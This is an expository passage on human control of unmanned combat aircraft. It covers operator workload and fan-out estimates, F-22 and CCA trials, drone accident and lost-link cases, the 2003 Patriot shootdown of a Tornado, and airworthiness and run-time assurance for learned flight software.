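Much of the research on UCAVs around 2000 aimed to make them as autonomous as possible. In *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations*, White (2001) instead expected that human operators would always remain in control to some degree. White worked at QinetiQ in Farnborough and cited two papers from the Cognitive Cockpit project.

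According to White, how an operator and a UCAV share decisions depends on political constraints as well as on how intelligent the UCAV system is. This division determines how much information they must exchange, what kind, and how the system should communicate it.

A UCAV might find a vehicle that could be a missile launcher. If the government requires a person to identify every target, the UCAV has to send a picture clear enough to identify the vehicle, probably showing the surrounding buildings, and wait for an answer. A short report may be enough if the rules allow the UCAV to attack any radar that transmits a known enemy signal inside a certain area. The aircraft and its software could be identical in both cases, but having a person identify the target requires a much better radio link and takes more of the operator's time.

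Better software therefore does not necessarily give the operator less to do. Even if a program learned to recognise launchers more accurately than he can, he would still have to examine every picture as long as the rule remained in force.

An air force wants to use the same aircraft under different political conditions, so White called for a command interface with variable autonomy. The interface would use information fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one picture, and software that helps the operator decide. PACT would suit this well because a squadron could set weapon release to level 3 and route-finding to level 5 for one campaign, then change either setting for the next without rewriting the software.

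White also wanted the operator to work in concert with the UCAV system instead of merely issuing commands and receiving information. "Partnership" is vague, as complementarity was in the crewed cockpit, but it implies that the interface should let the operator and the UCAV share facts that bear on each other's decisions, even when the operator has no new order to give. For example, the operator may know that friendly troops have moved into the valley, while the UCAV's sensors may show that it has fuel for only one more pass.

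The information available can in turn affect how decisions are shared. If a rule requires a person to identify the target but the link cannot carry a usable picture, commanders must give up the attack, find another source for the picture, or ask for a different rule. Political constraints and machine ability can also affect each other, since a government may relax a rule as a system proves reliable and tighten it after a mistake.

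### A Tornado pilot with four more aircraft

QinetiQ flight-tested such a partnership in 2006 and 2007, in trials for the Ministry of Defence at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. A Royal Air Force test pilot, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, flew a Tornado F2 fighter with a modified cockpit and directed four other aircraft, three of them simulated. The fourth was a converted BAC 1-11 airliner that stood in for a UCAV. According to FlightGlobal, a computer sent roll, pitch and speed commands straight to the airliner's autopilot.

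The pilot took control of the group partway through the flight and sent it to find and attack simulated moving targets on the ground. The work was divided as follows:

| Stage | The pilot | The software |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Chose the area | Organised the four aircraft and flew them |
| Possible target | Could order a picture | Detected the object and sent a simulated image |
| Choice of targets | Set the order of priority | Supplied the information |
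| Attack | Authorised it | Coordinated the aircraft and carried out the simulated bombing |

In PACT terms, the flying was roughly at level 5 and the attack at level 3. David Walker, the team's technical leader, said in The Engineer's *Flight plan* that the pilot gave only "top-level commands", such as an order to check an area and report anything of interest. The pilot always made the final decision on whether to fire.

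Blythe sent commands to the group, so he did not have to decide which aircraft should search which part of the area. The playbook interfaces that Miller and Parasuraman described work similarly. But a group command does not reduce the number of targets, and Blythe still had to put them in order and authorise the attacks.

Walker said the team was mainly interested in how controlling the drones would affect the pilot's own workload. Blythe said that managing the group was "no more difficult a demand than operating a sensor like a targeting pod", a remark that Flight International's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial* also carried. His testimony is useful because he had done the job in a real cockpit, but it is one test pilot's opinion. The published accounts give no workload scores, count of mistakes or comparison with a flight in which he had only the Tornado to manage.

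Blythe added that the trial had proved the system from the most difficult type of platform. The trial showed that one pilot could fly a fast jet and direct the group through a complete attack, but not whether an ordinary squadron pilot could do so in combat. To find that out, QinetiQ would have had to test several squadron pilots and have a missile radar lock on to the Tornado just as the drones' request for permission to bomb arrived.

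Simulating three of the four aircraft was a sensible way to save resources. All four appeared separately on the pilot's screens, and he could not give the real one, a BAC 1-11 airliner, special treatment because he did not know which it was. But the software for the other three ran on equipment in the back of the airliner, so the trial did not test what happens when four aircraft in different places each have their own radio problems. The team kept the aircraft within a few tens of kilometres of each other because greater distances might have broken the link.

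The ministry planned to use the results in Taranis, a British UCAV demonstrator, and in deciding how many crewed and unmanned aircraft to buy for long-range attack. QinetiQ returned to the idea in 2024, when the crew of a BAe 146 sent tasks in flight to a jet-powered Banshee target drone and several digital ones. Jennings (2024) reports that the messages used the format of Link 16, NATO's standard tactical data link, which should make it easier to direct drones from aircraft already in service.

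### Experiments with several vehicles

Laboratory experiments can measure what the QinetiQ flights left to the pilot's judgement. In their 2002 experiment, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper found that management by consent had some advantages over both manual control and management by exception. A plausible reason is that ready-made proposals saved the operators work, while having to approve each one made them look at it.

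Each of the 12 participants received either perfect or slightly imperfect advice, and did not know which. Not knowing made the test of trust realistic, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between them. Participants could also look at a three-dimensional view of the scene, but they used it only when they had little to do, and it did not appear to make them feel more present. If designers try to replace a pilot's lost sensations with a more realistic picture, the operator may have no time to look at it when he needs it most.

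The choice of task to automate also matters. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005), in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and with two. The pilots navigated, searched for targets and watched for system failures. Some had an autopilot, some had an audible failure alert, and some had neither. Each aid improved performance on the task it automated and on completing the mission, but only the autopilot also improved the search for targets, apparently because it freed attention that the pilots had been using to steer.

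People can supervise many more vehicles when the vehicles need only occasional decisions. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, which flew themselves until the operator redirected them to urgent new targets. Situation awareness and three measures of performance were significantly worse with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance is likely to fall markedly once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

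That threshold is more useful to a designer than the number of missiles. A missile on its way to a target doesn't need to save fuel for the journey home or keep sending pictures for the operator to interpret, so an operator who can manage 12 missiles may not be able to manage 12 combat aircraft.

Even good software can add to a supervisor's work if it interrupts too often. A new plan that is only slightly better than the old one may not be worth the time it takes to read. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested the effect of frequent replanning in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. They varied between trials how often a computer offered new schedules to people supervising a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Rapid replanning could raise their workload and worsen the whole system's performance.

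### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, call the number of vehicles one person can manage "fan-out". The simplest estimate is

*N* = 1 + *T*<sub>alone</sub> ÷ *T*<sub>attention</sub>,

where *T*<sub>alone</sub> is the time a vehicle can be left alone and *T*<sub>attention</sub> is the time it needs from the operator before he can leave it again.

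Suppose each aircraft can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. During those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to three other aircraft for 20 seconds each, so one operator can manage 1 + 60/20 = 4 aircraft.

The estimate assumes that every aircraft gets the operator's attention as soon as it needs it. If an aircraft has to wait 20 seconds each time, each interaction takes 40 seconds instead of 20, and the estimate falls to 1 + 60/40 = 2.5. The operator could then supervise two aircraft, or three if some delay is acceptable.

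Adding the whole wait in this way can be too pessimistic. It is right if the operator spends those 20 seconds working out what the aircraft has been doing, but if he spends them dealing with another aircraft, the formula counts some of his time twice. Even then, the wait matters because the aircraft is still circling, using fuel or flying towards a threat.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) separates these delays into the time an operator needs to get his bearings, the time a vehicle queues while he deals with another, and the time before he realises that a vehicle needs him. Including the delays cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because of the time operators took to notice that a vehicle needed them. Automation can shorten the queue but doesn't ensure that the operator notices a problem, and even with a highly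 automated system that acted by exception, the prediction fell by 36%.

Real limits are often lower than the simple formula suggests for other reasons too. In the example, the operator is busy 100% of the time with four aircraft, 75% with three and 50% with two. Even three aircraft put him above Cummings and Guerlain's threshold of about 70%.

The aircraft would also have to need the operator's attention at different times. In combat, one missile battery may threaten all four at once, and if the operator deals with them in order, the last waits a full minute. An average is a poor guide to such delays. The formula also treats the aircraft as independent, although an operator who sends one home may have to find another to cover its area.

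A fighter pilot also has his own aircraft to fly. Suppose that takes half his time. If he should be busy no more than 70% of the time, he has 20% left for drones, but one drone from the example needs 25%, so he should not supervise any. If each drone needed only 10 seconds of attention after every five minutes unattended, it would take about 3% of his time, and he could supervise six.

The figures are illustrative, but they explain why designers want the pilot to give a general order and let software handle the details. They also show how much of the pilot's time weapon decisions can take. If four drones each ask for permission to fire once every five minutes, and the pilot needs 30 seconds to judge each request, the requests alone take 40% of his time. Better flying software would not reduce that figure. White's analysis implies that rules about who must decide can limit the number of drones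 a pilot can supervise, even when the drones fly themselves perfectly.

### Directing a drone from an F-22

The US Air Force is trying to put a single-seat pilot in charge of combat drones. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over the Nevada Test and Training Range used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that often stands in for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) takes the date from the manufacturer's announcement. Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22, says the pilot sent directions to the drone through an open interface in the cockpit. The connection used L3Harris radios and data links, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

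General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* describes a later demonstration in which the F-22's pilot commanded the MQ-20 through Bashi, an interface made by the software company Autonodyne. The pilot ordered the MQ-20 to carry out tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol (guarding an area against enemy aircraft) and engage airborne threats.

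These commands leave very different amounts to the software. A changed waypoint specifies where to fly. An order to patrol is more like a play, because the drone has to choose its own turns and keep watch. An order to engage leaves even more to the software, and its meaning depends on whether the drone needs further approval before it fires.

A tablet is quick to add to an existing cockpit, but the pilot has to look at it and free a hand to use it, which a spoken command would not require. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, calls the new interfaces "simple and intuitive", but the announcement includes no measurements of how long pilots looked down or how often they chose the wrong command.

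Operators on the ground controlled the purpose-built CCAs at first. Military Times (2026) reported in February that a YFQ-42A, the General Atomics prototype, had followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours. Both CCA types flew beside crewed fighters during the summer, but the fighter pilots did not control them.

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a Collaborative Combat Aircraft in flight for the first time, using the YFQ-44A prototype built by Anduril. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's description of the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single drone. The drone's software turned these directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

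Unlike the British trials, the flight used a real combat drone, but only one. The Air Force has not published the list of directives, the pilot's workload or the number of times he had to correct the drone. The demonstration therefore shows that the connection works, but not how many drones the pilot could direct while fighting.

### Who decided to fire

Both CCA types have now launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The table shows the human's role in these launches and the other main events of 2026, as far as the Air Force and press reports have disclosed it.

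| Event | What the human decided | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| YFQ-44A missile firing, announced 15 July | Whether to release the missile | Ran the firing sequence within limits the pilot had set |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, early October | Which general orders to give | Flew the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |
| CCA formation flight, reported 10 November | Not published | Flew in formation and used tactics for long-range air combat |
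| YFQ-42A missile firing, November | Not published for this shot; the programme reserves weapon release to a human | Launched the missile; further details not published |
| Emerald Flag exercise, December | Not published | Not published |

The YFQ-44A carried its missile under the wing. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) describes the missile as inert and the target as digital, meaning it existed only as data. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the missile was tracking the target when it left the aircraft.

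The fullest statement about authority is in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, a release that the U.S. Air Force lists under 15 July 2026. It states that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously and that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. General Dale White, who manages major weapons programmes, says in the release that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

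The two statements are compatible, because deciding to fire and launching the missile are separate steps. But "pilot-defined parameters" could describe different arrangements. The pilot might approve one shot at one target a moment before launch, which would be PACT level 3. He might instead approve a target and let the drone time the launch, as long as the range and other conditions stay within his limits. In that case, a friendly aircraft could fly into the missile's path between his decision and the launch, so he would need a way to cancel and enough time to use it.

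The release also says that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". This is clear as a rule about who is in charge, but it cannot be literally true of a radio-controlled aircraft, because the operator has no control while the radio link is lost.

The YFQ-42A fired its missile over the China Lake range in California, again at a digital target. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, places the test in November, and Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes the Air Force's announcement of 30 November. Earlier flights with inert weapons had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely.

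A digital target can safely test whether the drone, the missile and the data link work together. It does not test the hardest part of the operator's decision, judging from the drone's information whether a distant aircraft is an enemy. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the operator's approval is a weak safeguard if he has only the drone's conclusion. It would be stronger if he could compare that conclusion with his own radar or another aircraft's report.

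### From one drone to an exercise

In November the Air Force's CCAs also began to fly in formation and practise fighting opponents beyond visual range as a group, using Shield AI's Hivemind software (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). If the drones can coordinate themselves, a pilot can give one order to the whole group, as Blythe did, but may then find it harder to tell which drone made a mistake.

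The next test is Emerald Flag, the first large exercise for CCAs. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed on 3 December 2026 that the drones had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) cites flight-tracking data showing two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s landing at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls the exercise the largest evaluation so far for the four aircraft.

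By 5 December the Air Force had published no results and had not said how many drones each pilot would direct. That ratio matters to the whole programme because the service wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032. Directing 100 of them at once would take 50 pilots at two drones each, but only 25 at four each. An exercise with many crewed aircraft could provide much better evidence than a demonstration with one F-22, if the Air Force records how quickly pilots answer the drones' requests and how well they fly their own aircraft while doing so.

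## Accidents, lost links and mistaken attacks

An unmanned combat aircraft carries no crew, but it can still crash onto people, collide with a crewed aircraft or attack the wrong target. These events have often had ordinary causes, such as a worn part, a confusing menu or a command that reached the wrong aircraft.

### Why early military drones crashed

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), written for the FAA, sorts accidents involving five types of American military unmanned aircraft by cause. Its "human factors" category covers flight crew mistakes, including those that poor displays, alarms or procedures encouraged. It counts maintenance errors separately, and an accident can have more than one cause.

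| Aircraft | Accidents | Involving human factors | Involving aircraft failure | How it landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 32 | 47% | 50% | A pilot beside the runway steered it |
| Shadow | 24 | 21% | 42%, plus 25% involving the automatic landing system | Automatically |
| Pioneer | 239 | 28% | 65% | A pilot watching from outside steered it |
| Predator | 12 | 67% | 42% | A pilot in a ground station steered it by camera |
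| Global Hawk | 3 | 1 accident | 1 accident | Automatically, following a stored plan |

The way each aircraft landed explains much of the variation. The Hunter's external pilot stood near the runway with a controller like a model-aircraft hobbyist's. Whenever the aircraft flew towards him, left and right on his controls were reversed from his point of view. Landing and take-off errors account for 10 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents and 53 of the Pioneer's 68. Without those accidents, the human-factors share would fall to about 23% for the Hunter, close to the Shadow's, and 8% for the Pioneer.

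The Shadow used a launcher and an automatic landing system instead of an external pilot. This prevented external pilot errors, but the landing system contributed to six of the 24 accidents.

The Predator's pilot had a stick, pedals and a camera with a 30-degree field of view. Six of the eight human-factors accidents involved procedural errors, and the design made some errors easy. One pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's working memory in flight. The keys for the lights were almost the same as those for cutting off the engine. The pilot could not override the autopilot with the flight controls, and switching it off through four menus took about seven seconds, long enough for a combat jet at 450 knots to travel 1.6 kilometres.

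The percentages are a poor guide to how careful the crews were. Williams's data covered only the most serious Predator accidents, while the Navy's list for the Pioneer also included lesser ones. The share of accidents caused by human error also depends on how often the aircraft breaks. If a drone has ten accidents from human error and ten from mechanical failure, human error accounts for 50%. If engineers cut the mechanical failures to two, that share rises to 83%, although the crews make no more mistakes.

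Many of the records were only a sentence long, so Williams had to use his own judgement in classifying them. Even so, he argues convincingly that making cheap aircraft mechanically reliable costs money, but that designers could have anticipated many of the human-factors accidents by studying the controls and procedures before the aircraft flew.

### Accident rates now

Unmanned aircraft still have a higher rate of serious accidents per flight hour than crewed aircraft. In the year to September 2023, the US Air Force recorded 2.91 "Class A" accidents per 100,000 hours for unmanned aircraft and 1.18 for crewed ones, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). A Class A accident kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or does more than $2.5 million of damage.

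Accident rates per hour make aircraft that make long flights look safer than rates per flight do. If a drone's flight lasts 20 hours and a fighter's lasts two, then at these rates the drone would have about 58 serious accidents per 100,000 flights and the fighter about 2.4. The hourly rate better measures the risk to people under a drone that circles all day, while the rate per flight matters more to a commander who needs the aircraft back.

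The numbers are also small. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) gives nine unmanned Class A accidents for 2023, seven for 2024 and three for 2025 up to August. The drop from nine to seven is well within ordinary variation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that the Air Force had its fewest Class A accidents in a decade in 2025, counting crewed and unmanned aircraft together, and the rate was lower still in the first months of 2026.

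Mechanical faults still cause some accidents. The drone in the Mediterranean crashed because a retaining ring failed and its propeller fell off, and no change to the operator's authority would have saved the aircraft. The ring failed about halfway through the 3,000 flight hours after which mechanics would have replaced it, and the part already had a history of wear and failure.

The same is true of the one CCA crash whose cause the manufacturer has published. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. The aircraft was destroyed, but nobody was injured. Investigators found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). An autopilot uses these values to work out how far to move the control surfaces. If the centre of gravity is further back than calculated, for example,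 a normal command to raise the nose may raise it too far.

General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, changed the software and had the YFQ-42 flying again by 21 May. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot designed for the prototype. The company's long experience with slower drones was therefore of limited help. The published cause is a miscalculation in basic flight control, not a bad tactical decision by the software or a mistake by the operator.

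### When the link is lost

A drone usually detects a lost link when no valid message has arrived for a set time. It then follows instructions that its operators loaded earlier. The main choices are these:

| Response | When it is useful | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The break is short, or the planners expected it | Nobody can stop the aircraft if the situation changes |
| Loiter | The link will probably come back soon | The aircraft burns fuel and flies a predictable pattern within range of the enemy |
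| Return | The break is long and there is enough fuel | The route may cross other traffic, or air defences that do not expect the aircraft |
| End the flight | The aircraft cannot stay inside its permitted area | It destroys the aircraft and may hurt people below |

Planners can combine these responses. A drone might carry on for ten seconds, climb to improve reception, circle for five minutes and then fly home. If the first wait is too short, every brief loss of signal interrupts the mission, but with a 30-second wait, an aircraft at 450 knots travels nearly 7 kilometres before it responds.

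The link can also fail in only one direction. An operator may still receive pictures from an aircraft that no longer receives his commands, so a live picture does not prove that he has control.

Stored instructions for a lost link can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from returning to base as programmed, and it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan and had a crewed fighter shoot it down before it could leave the country.

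The instructions for rare events are used least in normal flying. Williams describes a Global Hawk accident that shows the danger, although the crew still had contact with the aircraft. The aircraft developed a cooling problem and landed at an alternate airport already stored in its plan. When the crew commanded it to taxi, it accelerated towards 155 knots because a software bug had put that speed into the plan. It ran off the runway and its nose gear collapsed.

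Planners took three to five weeks to write and check a Global Hawk mission, but people can easily miss a mistake in a branch they never expect to use, whether in a mission plan or a PACT contract. Engineers should therefore test the lost-link and diversion plans in simulation as thoroughly as the main route, and show the operator important values, such as taxi speed, before the aircraft acts on them.

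### Authorisations that go out of date

A command can remain in a system after the reason for it has gone. In another of Williams's cases, a Shadow was damaged when its automatic landing system failed. The crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the damaged antenna did not receive it, and the ground station's software held the command until it was acknowledged. The same station then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land. That aircraft received the command, its engine stopped, and it crashed.

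The crew had skipped part of the checklist for taking over the second aircraft, and their display did not clearly show that the command was still active. A better design would attach every command to one aircraft, give it an expiry time, and delete it when the station switches to another aircraft.

Permission to attack can go out of date in the same way. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a parked missile launcher, and the link fails while the drone is five minutes away. During those minutes friendly troops may capture the launcher, or a bus may stop beside it. The operator may learn of the change but be unable to cancel the attack.

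A simple model shows how quickly a permission can lose its value. If events that would make the attack wrong occur at random at an average rate of *λ* per minute, the probability that none has occurred after *t* minutes is

*P* = e<sup>−*λt*</sup>.

If such an event happens once every ten minutes on average, *λ* is 0.1 per minute. The probability that the permission still fits is about 90% after one minute, 61% after five and 14% after 20. To keep this probability above 95%, the permission would have to expire after about 31 seconds. For an isolated radar where such an event happens once a day on average, the permission could last more than an hour under the same standard.

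No planner will know *λ* exactly, and an enemy who understands the rules may deliberately change the situation. But the model shows why one expiry time cannot suit every target. An authorisation should specify the target, the area, the time limit and the conditions for cancelling it. If the link breaks, the drone should normally treat an unused permission to fire as withdrawn, unless the person who gave it explicitly allowed for that.

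A 2012 Pentagon directive required designers of semi-autonomous armed drones to ensure that a drone that lost communications would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This rule prevents the drone from choosing a new target, but not from attacking an approved one after a bus has stopped beside it.

### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

Some of the best official evidence on human supervision under time pressure comes from Patriot, an American ground-based air defence system that detects, classifies and shoots down missiles and aircraft. At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The sequence below follows the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

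The computer first misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The aircraft was at nearly 18,000 feet and had begun descending towards its base, and its flight path matched the computer's criteria for such a missile. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The crew's screen therefore showed a missile coming straight at them.

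The battery then sent the aircraft an encrypted signal, which a friendly aircraft's "identification friend or foe" equipment should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most probably because its equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. An unencrypted mode could have provided another check, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery.

The operators had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

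The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, and the British inquiry found that they had complied with their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In PACT terms, the launch was closer to action by consent than to a computer acting alone, since the inquiry attributes it to the crew. But their consent added little protection, because the computer's classification and the lack of a reply both pointed them to the same wrong conclusion. Automation bias is hardest to overcome in cases like this, where operators have almost no information that contradicts the computer.

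The Defense Science Board (2005), summarising Patriot's performance in the war, describes its operating method as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, the lack of a reply is weak evidence of an enemy. If there were 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile and 1% of them failed to reply, 40 friendly aircraft would be silent for each missile. Checking flight paths would rule out most of the 40, but only if the criteria were strict. This calculation is simplified because the ratio counts ballistic missiles, and the computer had classified the Tornado as a different kind of missile.

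Accounts of the accident differ on its main cause. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes it mainly to decisions about software development, arguing that the malfunction arose from a wide gap between Army users and the contractors who wrote the software. The broad missile criteria support this view, but the British inquiry also listed the rules of engagement, crew training, the missing communications equipment, the route home and the Tornado's faulty identification equipment. It concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. Better software or a cockpit warning light might also have saved the Tornado.

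Turning the automation off would not have been the answer either. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements of ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably successful, and called the missile defence a substantial success. But after a Patriot battery later shot down a US Navy F/A-18, the American military effectively took the system offline, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Commanders' loss of trust in the system therefore also removed its protection.

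### What the Patriot case means for armed drones

Patriot is a ground-based missile system, and its operators were in the place they thought a missile was about to hit. A drone's operator is usually in less danger, and an air force can choose to lose a drone rather than risk shooting down a friendly aircraft. Self-defence is therefore a weaker reason for a drone to fire quickly, unless the drone is protecting a crewed fighter.

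The problem of identifying a target applies more directly to drones. Like the Patriot crew, a drone's operator needs a second source of evidence, time to examine it, and practice dealing with the computer's mistakes. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement in and control over Patriot's major actions, and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible.

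Some of the British remedies would work for drones with little change. The inquiry's reviewers wanted every aircraft's identification equipment checked by an exchange of signals after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. A drone could make the same check and send any warning to its operator, who could then keep the drone away from friendly batteries until their crews knew it was coming.

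A drone that has lost its link needs protection from mistaken attack by friendly air defences even more, because nobody can tell it to turn away from a battery that has mistaken it for a missile. Planners should give air defence units the drone's automatic return route before the flight.

Mistaken attacks have continued since 2003. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, and that its pilot ejected safely. Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. The report does not establish what part automation played in any of these cases, and the investigation of the F-16's loss is still under way. The cases show that experienced forces still mistake their own side's aircraft for targets, so the operator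 of an armed drone cannot assume that the picture he receives is correct.

### Proving that an aircraft is airworthy

An airworthy aircraft is safe to fly within stated limits. Before a regulator approves a crewed design, the manufacturer must show that its structure, engines, controls and other systems can withstand normal use and likely failures. The more harm a failure could do, the less likely it must be. For a large airliner, the usual standard is that a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

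Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate below one in a billion per flight hour by flying. If an aircraft flies *n* hours without a particular failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, at 95% confidence. The demonstration would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, while General Atomics' Predator family has flown a little over nine million hours in more than 30 years.

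Engineers therefore combine tests with analysis. If two independent units each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. But two computers running the same faulty program are not independent. If the program miscalculates the centre of gravity, both will make the same error.

Military authorities set their own standards and may accept more risk than civil regulators. For an unmanned aircraft, they also have to decide whom the standard protects. With nobody on board, the main concern is the safety of people on the ground and in other aircraft.

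In the early 2000s, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority approached the certification of unmanned aircraft by comparing the harm they could do on impact with the harm crewed aircraft could do, and by starting from the standards for the most similar crewed aircraft. D. R. Haddon and C. J. Whittaker, who worked for the authority, published a paper on certification standards for civil unmanned aircraft in *The UAV Special Issue* (2003) of *The Aeronautical Journal*.

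The basic measure was kinetic energy,

*E* = ½*mv*²,

where *m* is the aircraft's mass and *v* its speed on impact. The method considered both a forced descent at a speed slightly above the stall and a much faster dive after a loss of control. A light aircraft that can dive very fast might therefore need to meet a stricter standard than its weight suggests.

Williams's figures for weight and cruising speed imply that a 330-pound Shadow at 82 knots has about 130,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a 26,750-pound Global Hawk at 345 knots has about 190 million, roughly 1,400 times as much. It would make little sense to apply the same rules to both merely because neither has a pilot on board.

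Kinetic energy is easy to calculate early in a design, but it doesn't account for the number of people below, the chance of hitting another aircraft, or weapons. An armed drone could do far more harm by bombing the wrong building than by crashing into it, so designers need a separate safety case for the decision to release a weapon.

### Testing software that changes or learns

For conventional safety-critical software, engineers list what the program must do, link each requirement to specific parts of the code, and test those parts. This is harder when the program's behaviour changes with the situation. For instance, a system that adjusts its help to the pilot's workload may work properly at every level of automation but fail while switching between them.

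Software trained by machine learning is also difficult to test. Its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that training adjusts, and no single line of code corresponds to a rule such as "do not turn towards the fighter". A test team can see what the software did in the situations they tried, but a small change in the situation may produce a very different response.

Testers cannot try every situation an aircraft's software might face. Software with only ten inputs, each of which could take ten values, would have ten billion possible combinations. A real aircraft has many more inputs, and the order of events matters too. Simulation can cover far more cases than test flights, but it will miss any problem that the simulator does not reproduce.

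Testing is harder if the software keeps learning after approval. Engineers can repeat a test on a frozen program and expect the same result, but if the program changes itself in service, the earlier tests were done on a different version. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes the two cases for this reason. The practical course for a combat aircraft is to freeze the software before a flight, use the recorded data to train a new version on the ground, and test that version before installing it.

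EASA had not settled its AI rules by the autumn of 2026, and civil guidance would not bind an air force anyway. Approving software changes one set at a time, as the technical authorities did after the YFQ-42A crash, is reasonable for a test programme, but a fleet of hundreds will need a standard that engineers can apply to every new version.

### Limits that operate in flight

Engineers can limit what learned software can do instead of having to prove that it always behaves well. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a simpler program monitors the aircraft and switches control to a tested backup if the learned software is about to cross a safety limit. The backup then performs a simple action, such as levelling the wings or turning away. The standards organisation ASTM International published a method for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021 to cover aircraft more generally.

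Auto GCAS uses the same logic to protect an aircraft from its pilot's mistakes. The monitor only has to check whether the aircraft can still recover after a manoeuvre, not whether the manoeuvre is clever. That is a much simpler task, so engineers can test it thoroughly.

For example, suppose a drone is closing on a fighter at 30 metres per second. The backup takes half a second to respond and can then reduce the closing speed by 3 metres per second every second. Before the closing stops, the drone will travel

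30 × 0.5 + 30² ÷ (2 × 3) = 165 metres

towards the fighter. With a 50-metre safety margin, the monitor must take over when the two aircraft are 215 metres apart. The learned software can do what it likes beyond that distance, and engineers can change its tactics without having to redesign the limit.

The calculation fails if the monitor receives incorrect data. In November 2000 a Fire Scout was hovering at 500 feet when damaged antennas caused its altimeter to read 2 feet. When commanded to land, it descended 2 feet, and the control system registered a touchdown and shut down the engine. A monitor using the same altimeter would have allowed the shutdown. A separate height measurement, such as one from satellite navigation, might have revealed the error.

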